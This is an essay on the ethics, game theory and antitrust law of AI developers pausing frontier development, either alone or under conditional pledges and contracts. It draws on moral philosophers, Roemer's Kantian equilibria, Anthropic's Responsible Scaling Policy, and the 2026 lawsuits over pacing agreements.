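Sometimes nobody knows whether one more act of restraint would matter. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, asks why a shopper should not buy a factory-farmed chicken, given that the butcher won't notice one purchase. Suppose the butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. If the day's sales come to 67, he orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one shopper had stayed away. If they come to exactly 50, each of the 50 shoppers could have spared 25 chickens by not buying.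 A shopper who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group of that kind. Her purchase therefore adds, on average,

1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken's suffering.

The size of the crate does not affect the expected harm of buying a chicken. Kagan concludes that consequentialism condemns buying it, assuming that the chicken suffers more than the shopper enjoys eating it.

The same reasoning can support a pause. Suppose there are five developers, and risk falls by 50 units if enough of them pause. One developer knows that two of its rivals will pause but thinks the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to five. Its pause matters only if the number is three, so it has a 1 in 5 chance of lowering risk by 50 units, an expected reduction of 10 units. It should pause if what it would lose by pausing, including any harm to safety, amounts to less than 10 units.

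Kagan admits that the argument depends on shoppers not knowing how many others will buy. He imagines a shopper who has proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. Her purchase would bring the total to 67 and change nothing, so consequentialists have no objection to it, unless it encourages others to eat chicken. AI developers are often closer to this shopper than to an ordinary one, because there are few of them and they announce many of their plans. If a developer knows that all its rivals will continue and that one pause is not enough, it can't justify pausing by the chance that its pause will make the difference.

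Even a small chance that pausing alone would prevent a catastrophe can matter. Parfit points out that nuclear reactor designers would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of failure if many components run that chance every day. Cutting the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point saves 8 million lives on average. But if pausing alone raises the risk by a tenth of a point, the average loss is just as large. The decision is more important because so many lives are at stake, but a developer still needs to know whether pausing would raise or lower the risk.

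Other contributions seem too small for anyone to notice. Parfit imagines a thousand people who each have a pint of water, and a cart that will divide whatever they pour into it among a thousand wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint. Parfit thinks each person ought to pour in their pint because together they relieve the men's thirst. Kagan denies that every difference in such a case can be too small to notice. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, which causes no pain when all are off and agony when all are on. If no single switch ever changed the victim's answer to "Are you in pain?", he would still answer "No" with all of them on. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel, and anyone who flips a switch may be flipping that one.

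Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defends another view, that an act can help bring about a result even if it won't affect whether the result occurs. Someone who votes for Hillary Clinton can regard her vote as progress towards a victory without thinking it will decide the election. *What Is the Point of Helping?*, which criticises this view, describes such help as a causal contribution that is not superfluous. The difficulty is explaining why anyone should make the contribution if the result would be the same without it.

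These arguments give little support to pausing when it is certain that no other developer will. Parfit's principle applies only to people who believe that enough others will act, and a pause can hardly be progress towards a general slowdown that everyone knows will not happen. The arguments matter more to a developer that is one of several still deciding whether to pause.

### Handing the lead to a less careful rival

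Suppose a careful developer has a 0.7 chance of finishing an extremely capable system first, and a 0.10 risk of causing a disaster if it does. Its rival has a 0.3 chance of finishing first and a 0.20 risk. The numbers are invented. The total risk is

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.07 + 0.06 = 0.13.

If the careful developer stops and the rival is then certain to finish first, the total risk becomes the rival's risk. If that is still 0.20, stopping has raised the total from 0.13 to 0.20. Stopping lowers the total only if the rival's risk falls below 0.13, a drop of more than 35 percent. It might fall that far, because a company with no close competitor can run more tests before release. It might also rise, if the rival relied on safety research that the careful developer no longer does.

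Other assumptions give different results:

| Change to the example | Risk if the careful developer continues | Risk if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Without a competitor, the rival cuts its risk to 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| The stop gives the rival a 40 percent chance of stopping too | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| The rival's risk rises to 0.25 without the other's safety research | 0.13 | 0.25 |
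| The careful developer has only a 0.1 chance of finishing first | 0.19 | 0.20 |

In the last row, a developer that is unlikely to win barely changes the total risk by staying in the race. Stopping would lower the risk if it made the rival even slightly more careful. Companies with a small chance of winning therefore have a weaker excuse for racing than the leader does, at least if the excuse is that they would make the winner safer.

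The careful developer can also slow down without stopping. If it slows down enough to cut its own risk to 0.05, and its chance of finishing first falls only to 0.6, the total risk is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. This is lower than 0.13, even though the rival is no safer.

Anthropic gave a reason of this kind when it dropped its promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In the example, the rival blazes ahead whenever the careful developer stops, but stopping lowers the total in some rows and raises it in others. Kaplan's reason is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how dangerous the competitors are and how they would respond.

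The policy claims only that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe", and the example shows that this is possible. To show that it is likely, Anthropic would need several kinds of evidence. Outside evaluators would have to run the same tests on its models and its rivals' models, at similar levels of capability, to find out whether it really is the careful developer. Forecasters would have to estimate its chance of reaching dangerous capabilities first. Its earlier delays could also help show how rivals respond. Anthropic's reason would be stronger if rivals hired its staff and shortened their testing while it held back Mythos, and weaker if they used the time to improve their own safeguards.

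Anthropic also argues that developers that pause would lose their ability to do safety research. This is plausible if the pause lasts a few years, because a company without competitive products would eventually run short of money and up-to-date models to study. The argument is weaker for a pause of a few weeks, since researchers can keep studying the models they already have and, under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, may use even the newest model for safety work.

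Even good evidence on these points would not fully justify dropping the promise, because a promise can influence others before anyone has to keep it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the old policy as being tied to the mast. Ulysses had himself tied up because he expected to want to steer towards the Sirens, and the rope was useful only because he could not undo it.

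Readers disagree about what Anthropic had promised. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quotes an article that says such commitments require developers to delay their work "if needed", and thinks it would be odd to read into this an unstated exception for cases in which rivals don't delay. But the article describes such commitments in general, not the terms of Anthropic's policy, and it also discusses "escape clauses". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and he asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" If other developers reason the same way, Anthropic's decision has started one of Glover's spirals, and a full comparison would have to include the decision's effect on their promises.

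### Fair shares and other people's refusal

Even if a lone pause would do some good, the developer may object that it shouldn't have to bear the burden of its rivals' misconduct. In *The demands of beneficence* (1993), the philosopher Liam Murphy builds a theory of beneficence, the duty to promote the good of others, around a similar thought. He proposes that a principle of beneficence should not demand more of a person as fewer others comply with it. On his view, each person has to promote the good only as much as the principle would require if everyone complied.

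This does not excuse a developer that does nothing. Suppose a safe outcome requires every developer to pause for 12 months. Pausing costs each developer $100 million a month if all pause, but $400 million a month if it pauses alone, because customers leave for its rivals. If all complied, each would spend $1.2 billion over the 12 months. A developer pausing alone would reach that sum after three months. If Murphy's limit applies to cost, that developer may owe a three-month pause, provided that a short pause does some good, but not the other nine months.

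*Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) objects that the people in need shouldn't have to suffer for others' moral failings either, and that they have far more to lose than those who could help. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (2023) agrees with Murphy and the philosophers L. J. Cohen and David Miller that it is unfair when some people have to make up for others' failures, but holds that they ought to do it anyway. On this view, those who refuse to contribute commit two wrongs, one against the people they fail to help and another, which the article calls "burden dumping", against the people who have to do more as a result.

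Glover's paper compares someone who stops pushing a broken-down car, and so makes the others push harder, with someone who doesn't vote, which adds nothing to other voters' work. A developer that races while others pause is like the person who stops pushing, because it takes the others' customers and makes their restraint more costly. They have a legitimate complaint against it, and might be entitled to compensation or to ask a government to make that company bear the cost of restraint too. But they have no such complaint against the public, whose safety is at stake.

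Murphy's limit is also less convincing when the duty is to stop endangering people. A driver can't defend doing 50 in a 30 zone by saying that he would slow down if the other drivers did. Keeping to the speed limit may put him at a greater disadvantage when everyone else ignores it, but that doesn't entitle him to put pedestrians at risk. Whether Murphy's limit helps a developer therefore depends on whether its pause is a sacrifice to help others or an end to its own dangerous conduct.

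A rival's refusal to do its part might also excuse a developer if the two ought to act together. Goodin, in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, accepts this excuse only from someone who would do their part if the others did. If everyone is unwilling, nobody is excused. For example, neither Slice nor Patch, the two doctors who both stayed at home, can use the other's unwillingness as an excuse.

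A rival's unwillingness to pause excuses a developer only if the developer is willing to pause and the rival really would refuse. Suppose two developers each say they would pause if the other did. If both are sincere, neither has this excuse, because the other is willing. They may still be excused for not knowing that the other was willing, but only until they have had a reasonable chance to find out. If both are insincere, neither is excused, because neither is willing to pause.

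On some views, a developer still has a reason to do its part when the others refuse. Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, rejects what he calls the willingness requirement, the claim that people have reasons based on what a group could do only if enough of its members are willing to cooperate. He thinks people sometimes have a reason to do their part alone. This is hard to accept when acting alone does harm, as it would if Slice went to the hospital without Patch. But stronger reasons can outweigh this one. Slice may have some reason to do his part of the operation and a much better reason not to make the patient suffer.

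### Risks that people have not accepted

The careful developer in the example can continue and leave the world with a total risk of 0.13, or stop and leave it with 0.20. If only the total matters, it should continue. But continuing also means a 0.07 chance that the developer itself will cause a disaster, killing people who never agreed to the danger, and stopping reduces that chance to zero. Someone who believes in a constraint against imposing grave risks without consent thinks the developer's own chance of causing a disaster matters even when others behave worse.

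Bernard Williams's story about Jim is the best-known case of this kind. Pedro is about to shoot twenty villagers, but will let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Woodard notes that most people who discuss the story take it to show that utilitarianism overlooks the special importance of what Jim himself does. Jim would be a killer if he accepted, while Pedro would be responsible for the deaths if Jim refused.

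The constraint can't forbid every risk imposed without consent, since even driving to work exposes pedestrians to a danger they haven't accepted. Societies permit driving because the risk to each person is small, nearly everyone benefits, and the public can change the rules. A 10 percent risk of worldwide disaster is much larger, people can't avoid it by staying indoors, and so far they have had little say in whether companies may take it.

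A developer might answer that the public should want it to continue. The same people are in danger either way, and each faces a risk of 0.13 if it continues and 0.20 if it does not. If they understood the choice, they might well consent. This is a strong reply if the figures are right, because the developer would not be sacrificing some people for others. But it appeals to consent that nobody has given. A surgeon who is sure that an operation is in her patient's interest still asks the patient. She may operate without asking if he is unconscious and will die before he wakes. AI companies have months or years to put the question to legislatures and the public.

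The developer is also a biased judge of the figures, since it chose 0.10 for itself and 0.20 for its rival and profits if people believe both. The constraint therefore seems most plausible as a demand for justification. A developer that continues should give its estimates to the people it endangers, along with an independent check of those estimates and some way to refuse. If it can't, it has little basis for claiming that those people would have agreed.

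### What if every developer did the same?

Immanuel Kant's test for an act is whether the person could will that everyone act on the principle behind it. The test doesn't depend on what others will actually do. A developer whose principle is "continue whatever the danger" would have to will that every developer do so, including the ones it fears most.

Glover doubts that tests of this kind settle much, because it isn't clear how to describe the act. Lying to prevent a murder could be described as telling a lie, which we may not want everyone to do, or as telling a lie to prevent a murder, which we may want everyone to do. A careful developer would describe its own principle as "continue only while a more dangerous rival would otherwise lead".

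This narrower principle is surprisingly demanding. Suppose every developer follows it and knows how dangerous the others are. The most dangerous developer must stop because it has no worse rival. The next most dangerous must then stop because no worse rival is still active, and so on until all of them have stopped. If instead each wrongly believes that the others are more dangerous, all of them continue. The principle would do no harm if every developer followed it and judged itself accurately, but companies tend to judge their own precautions favorably.

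The economist John Roemer formalized a related idea. In ordinary game theory, a player chooses what is best for her given what the others do. Roemer (2019), in *How We Cooperate*, describes cooperating players as taking the actions they would like others to take. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer compares a payoff of 3 if both pause with 1 if both continue, so both pause, even though each would do better to continue, whatever the other did. If all players would most like everyone to take the same action, the outcome in which they all take it is a simple Kantian equilibrium.

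The name "Kantian" is somewhat misleading. Kant asked what a person could rationally will as a law, while Roemer's players judge by their own preferences and may be entirely selfish. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a hazard of 0.04, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so Kantian players in Roemer's sense would race. Kant would hardly have accepted a principle that endangers the public for profit just because both firms preferred it.

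Simple Kantian equilibria generally don't exist when players differ. Suppose a large and a small developer can each cut back their training. Each unit either one cuts raises each developer's payoff by 4, because it lowers the risk. Cutting x units also lowers the developer's own payoff, by x²/2 for the large developer and 2x² for the small one. The large developer would like both to cut by 8 units, and the small one would like both to cut by 2, so they don't agree on a common action.

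Roemer (2018) deals with this by considering proportional changes. A set of actions is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no player would like to multiply everyone's action by the same number. Here the large developer cuts by 6 units and the small one by 3. If both multiplied their cuts by r, each would have benefits of 4 × 9r = 36r and costs of 18r². The difference, 36r − 18r², is highest when r = 1, so neither wants to scale the cuts up or down. Roemer proves that, when each player always gains (or always loses) from others doing more, these equilibria are Pareto efficient, which means that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

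| What the developers do | Large developer's cut | Small developer's cut | Large developer's payoff | Small developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does what is best for itself | 4 | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| Multiplicative Kantian equilibrium | 6 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Equal gains for both | 6.4 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Only the large developer makes its Kantian cut | 6 | 1 | 10 | 26 |

In the Kantian equilibrium, the large developer gains 6 and the small one gains nothing, compared with when each pursues its own interest. The small developer could reasonably call this unfair. Grillo (2026) suggests a different way to universalise, in which players count as acting alike when they gain equally from cooperation. In this example, the large developer would cut by about 6.4 units and the small one by about 2.7, and each would gain 3.9.

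The last row of the table applies to a developer whose rivals won't cooperate. The large developer ends up with 10, less than the 12 it would have had by acting selfishly, and the small one gets 26. The large developer's restraint still raises the total cut from 5 units to 7, so the public is safer. Universalisation gives a developer a reason for restraint here other than self-interest. But in the example of the careful developer and its rival, the same reasoning would require the careful one to stop even if this raised the risk of disaster from 0.13 to 0.20. The test considers only what would happen if everyone complied, so it can't identify the risk of complying when others don't.

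### What rivals will do and what they could do

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own predictable misconduct can change what they ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) begins with an example in which you are invited to an ex-partner's wedding. The best thing you can do is go and be pleasant. But if you go, you will freely decide to get drunk and ruin the day, which would be the worst outcome. Declining is second best. Actualists say you should decline because of what you would do if you went, while possibilists say you should accept because you could go and behave well.

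Both views have an unattractive side. On possibilism, you should make a choice that will in fact spoil the wedding. On actualism, your own bad character excuses you from a duty, so someone with more self-control would have to attend and you would not.

The standard debate between actualists and possibilists concerns a person's own later choices. PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* defines the disputed cases as those in which someone could do a thing well but would actually do it badly. Doing it well would be best, doing it badly would be worst, and not doing it at all comes in between. If the debate extends to other people's choices, a developer whose rivals could pause but won't faces a similar question. An actualist tells the developer to choose based on what its rivals will do. A possibilist might tell it to pause, because that is its part in the best thing they could all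 do together.

Woodard explores an extension of this kind in Jim's case. He argues that Jim's reasons may depend on what Pedro could do and not just on what Pedro will do. The best thing the two men could do together is for Jim to refuse and Pedro to free all the villagers, and Jim has some reason to do his part even though Pedro won't do his. Woodard claims only that this explanation of Jim's reluctance is at least as promising as one based on the special importance of Jim's own acts.

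Actualism seems the better guide to how a developer should act on predictions about its rivals. A developer doesn't control its rivals, and if a disaster happens, it doesn't help the people who die that those rivals could have prevented it. What rivals could do still matters before their plans are settled, because a developer can use this to judge whether persuasion or an agreement is worth trying. It also matters for blame, since a rival that could have stopped but didn't can't shift its responsibility onto a developer that predicted it would continue.

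But a company that reasons as an actualist about its rivals must reason the same way about itself. The careful developer plans to stay in the race and keep its risk at 0.10. If it does, the total risk is 0.13, lower than the 0.20 that results from stopping. But it may act as the wedding guest does. Under pressure from investors and a close rival, it might shorten its tests and let its own risk rise to 0.25. The total would then be 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.235, and stopping would have been safer.

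However, the developer has some control over its own future care, unlike its rival's conduct. It can publish in advance the tests a model must pass, or give outside evaluators the right to delay a release, to make it harder to cut corners later. If it declines to take such steps, it can't reasonably ask anyone to rely on the figure of 0.10.

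## Can a conditional promise turn joint restraint into something each can do?

A developer that is afraid to pause alone can promise to pause if enough others do the same. This conditional commitment is attractive because the developer can make and keep it without anyone's help. If too few rivals pause, the developer can continue without breaking its promise or letting a less careful company take the lead.

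All the developers can keep their conditional promises while nobody pauses. If two developers each promise to pause if the other does, and both continue, neither has broken its promise. Regan's Whiff and Poof were in much the same position when neither pushed. The promise also fails the compliance test, because an inspector who finds a developer still training a model can't tell whether it has broken its promise without knowing how many others have paused.

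### Five developers with different conditions

Suppose five developers, A to E, each announce that they will pause if and only if at least a certain number of the five, themselves included, pause. A and B each require 2, C requires 3, and D and E each require 5.

If nobody is pausing, a developer that paused would bring the total to only 1, which isn't enough for any of them, so all five keep their promises by continuing. If all five are pausing, the total of 5 is enough for everyone, so they keep their promises by pausing. The outcome in which only A, B and C pause is also stable. Their total of 3 is enough for each of them, but if D or E joined, the total would be only 4, which isn't enough for either.

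If E raises its requirement to 6, five developers can't satisfy it, so E drops out. At most four could then pause, so D, which requires 5, drops out as well. That leaves A, B and C, so at most three developers pause instead of five.

A requirement of 6 can make sense, because E may want a sixth company, perhaps a foreign one, to pause too. If that company joined and also required 6, all six could pause, whereas at most three can pause without it.

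None of these promises gives anyone a reason to go first. With the original numbers, if A paused without waiting for anyone, B and then C could join, but the pause would stop at three developers because D requires 5. If D required only 4, D would follow C, and E would follow D. A lone pause can therefore achieve much more than its direct effect on risk, but only if each new pause happens to satisfy the next rival's condition.

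### Willingness, pledges and contracts

On September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. These endorsements, like Hassabis's remark in January about supporting a pause, express willingness and help developers find out who might cooperate. But they don't include a number, a date or a definition of slowing down, so a company that later goes ahead at full speed hasn't clearly broken a commitment.

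A public pledge with a threshold is more precise. If A announces that it will stop all training runs above a stated size once one rival does, B can work out what its own pause would achieve, and outsiders can tell if A breaks the pledge. A can still withdraw it, as Anthropic withdrew its unconditional one. And five companies could all keep such pledges without any of them pausing.

A binding contract can prevent that outcome. The developers sign before anyone pauses, and each writes its requirement next to its signature. The contract then binds the largest group of signers whose size meets every member's requirement. The table shows how many developers the contract binds after each signature, for two signing orders.

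| Signatures so far | Bound if they sign in the order A, B, C, D, E | Bound if they sign in the order E, D, C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The contract eventually binds all five, whatever order they sign in. D and E can sign first without risk, because their signatures don't oblige them to do anything until the other three have signed.

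A contract can help even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, suppose a contract to pause takes effect only if both developers sign. If one developer signs, the other gets 3 by signing, because both then pause, and 1 by refusing, because both continue. If the first refuses, the other gets 1 either way, so signing is never worse than refusing and is better when the other developer signs too.

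Once both have signed, a developer would still gain 1 unit by secretly continuing while its rival paused. To deter this, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 1 unit. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 2 units. Unlike a pledge, a contract therefore needs inspectors and a court or arbitrator.

The developers' requirements also affect who will want to sign. Suppose each pause is worth 2 units to every developer, including the one that pauses. Pausing costs A and B 3 units each, C 5 units, and D and E 9 units each. The requirements of 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5 are then the smallest numbers of pausing developers, itself included, at which each developer does better than if nobody paused. E, for example, gains 5 × 2 − 9 = 1 if all five pause, but would lose 1 if it were one of only four.

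But E can do better still by not signing. The contract would then bind only A, B and C, and E would get 3 × 2 = 6 without pausing. A, B and C could remove this incentive by requiring 5 as well. E's refusal would then leave everyone with 0, so E would rather sign and get 1. But if E refuses for some other reason, the stricter condition would prevent even the smaller pause that A, B and C could have had.

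### Anthropic's conditions

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Commitment | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
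| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

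A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and looks likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective scale normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9). METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up doesn't settle whether this has happened, because it covers only well-specified tasks and the policy's baseline is progress made without significant help from AI.

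Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which one competitor lacks strong safeguards, even though Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for dropping the unconditional promise. In the five-developer example, the commitment to match competitors applies only if every competitor has strong safeguards, so a single careless company is enough to cancel it. If every developer adopted the same commitment and none could make a strong safety argument, all could go ahead without breaking it.

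The commitment for a company in the lead doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on Anthropic's position rather than on its rivals' restraint. If every developer adopted it, any company clearly ahead with a highly capable model would have to hold back until it could show that the model was safe or its lead had shrunk.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply, and says it will then use its best judgment. Since both commitments to delay require clear or strong evidence, they tend not to bind the company when it knows little about its rivals. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* reverses the burden of proof. It suggests that a laboratory should commit to a speed limit, with an exception if keeping to it would mean falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". A company that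 knows little about its rivals must then keep to the limit. This seems the better default, since otherwise a company could escape its commitment by choosing not to learn about its rivals.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause AI development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, once systems for checking this existed. The statement appeared in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that help to build their successors. Anthropic thought a pause by one laboratory was "achievable immediately" but would mostly change who was in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

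"Expect" is weaker than "promise", and Anthropic gave neither a number of participants nor a date, so its position is a statement of willingness, though an unusually detailed one. That position is compatible with Amodei's rejection of a pause in November if Anthropic wants the world to have the option but doesn't want to use it yet. But a rival deciding whether to count on Anthropic would have good reason to ask which kinds of restraint its June statement still covers.

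### A pledge for researchers

A proposal from May 2026 applies the same idea to laboratory employees. Each researcher would promise to stop work that advances AI capabilities for at least K months (K is not yet chosen) if enough peers across the frontier laboratories made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A preliminary survey would identify the conditions under which researchers would join.

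A website would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the company. Researchers could then see when the pledge was close to taking effect, and even if it never did, the public would see how many researchers were willing to give something up. The suggested list of companies included Alibaba and DeepSeek in China as well as the leading American laboratories.

The obstacles are serious. Organisers would have to confirm that signatories worked at these companies without their employers finding out. Researchers might lose their jobs, and some foreign staff in the United States would have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. Chinese researchers could face government scrutiny. One reader estimated that less trustworthy laboratories were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need their staff too. Progress may also depend more on computing power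 than on researchers, in which case a walkout would slow it less.

Secrecy also makes the pledge hard to enforce, because people who don't know who signed can't tell who broke it by staying at work after the trigger. The person who proposed the pledge did not plan to run it and offered the idea to anyone who would.

The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed two months later, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The statement's signatories requested pacing tools but did not promise to stop work if others did. An employer can endorse such a request much more easily than a walkout by its own staff.

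### What the conditions have to specify

Developers can't count how many have paused until they agree on what pausing means. Suppose developer A counts a delay like Anthropic's, during which smaller-scale research continued, while developer B counts only a halt to all capability research. A may then think the condition in B's promise has been met when B thinks it hasn't. The definition therefore has to state which work stops, above what size or capability, and whether a company may still use its existing models to improve later ones.

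A conditional promise also needs a trigger. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, that is based on tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers learn of the result. They then pause work on similar models while the problem is investigated, and resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme sets when a pause begins and ends, but the developers still have to trust whoever runs the tests.

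Limits on AI development are harder to verify than limits on many weapons. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Developers could follow the treaty's example and limit only what inspectors can check, such as very large training runs, but progress might then shift to work that the limit doesn't cover. Inspectors also have to find a secret advance while other developers still have time to respond.

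Without an exit rule, one withdrawal can lead to others. If E leaves a pause by all five developers, D leaves too, and A, B and C remain. If A, one of the least demanding developers, leaves instead, the total falls to 4, so D and E also leave. Only B and C are then left, which is too few for C, and once C goes, B has no partner and the pause ends. A contract could prevent some of these collapses by giving a developer in breach 30 days to return before anyone else may leave, though its rivals would bear the risk in the meantime.

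New companies create a different problem. Suppose all five developers are pausing when a sixth begins to train frontier models. Five developers are still pausing, so every promise still binds, and the newcomer can take the lead. If the promises required every frontier developer to pause, the newcomer could release all the others by refusing. One compromise would be for the pausing companies to stay paused while the newcomer was well behind and resume if it came close to their level. They would keep their lead without having to race as soon as a small company appeared.

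Foreign developers raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the example, E might have set its requirement at 6 to ensure that a Chinese developer takes part. The AI Futures Project suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although its Plan A puts international coordination first. Starting domestically could meet the conditions of developers who mainly worry about another American company, but not E's.

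### Would a pause agreement be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks like one because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

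The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. According to Felstead, a company that decides for itself to pause under public pressure faces little risk, because there is no agreement. A formal pact to pause could be illegal per se. An arrangement in which each company separately hires the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties make a pause more reliable but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

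A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers may not want to go through years of litigation to test this.

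Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports a more optimistic view from David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division. He thinks agreements to prevent catastrophic risks promote competition and that the law protects them as ancillary restraints, which are limits that serve a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories have made their position worse by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented joint safety protocols as the aim and slower releases as a consequence. Common standards also carry a risk. Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner emissions technology agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI developers that agree on a minimum level of safety should therefore leave each other free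 to exceed it.

Even saying that one is willing to slow down can lead to a lawsuit. On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint contains no internal documents and relies instead on press reports and the executives' own words. The plaintiffs claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

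Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Lehane's position is that the three companies need no waiver to work together on safety.

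These are allegations, and endorsing the same essay may not amount to agreeing to its proposals. But a pledge with a threshold would give plaintiffs better evidence. If A publishes a promise to pause once B does, and B publishes the same promise about A, their pauses are hard to describe as independent decisions.

Most of the proposed remedies would leave the Sherman Act as it is. In March 2026, Felstead suggested in Lawfare that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reissue guidance stating that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. New guidance could also explain when they would treat a pause agreement the same way. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it expects to challenge a particular plan. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the antitrust division,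 Stanley Woodward, has offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. Woodward also alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. That statement is a good template for sharing news of a dangerous model, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on when to release one.

Federal agencies can use guidance and review letters to tell companies what they intend to do, but these can't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as those in *Buist*, from suing. Only Congress could give full protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects joint research, but only in part, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm adds that companies would have to consider trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders.

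Few antitrust specialists support a new exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a way for leading companies to keep out competitors. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of experts opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and the answers are anonymous, but the panel's view is close to that of officials from both parties.

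The objections apply less to a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Such a law would also be harder to use as cover for a cartel, since Congress or an agency would set the thresholds instead of the companies. It would replace the conditional promises of the developers it covers, because each would have to stop whatever the others did. In the example, E would have to stop too, even if the foreign company it was worried about did not.
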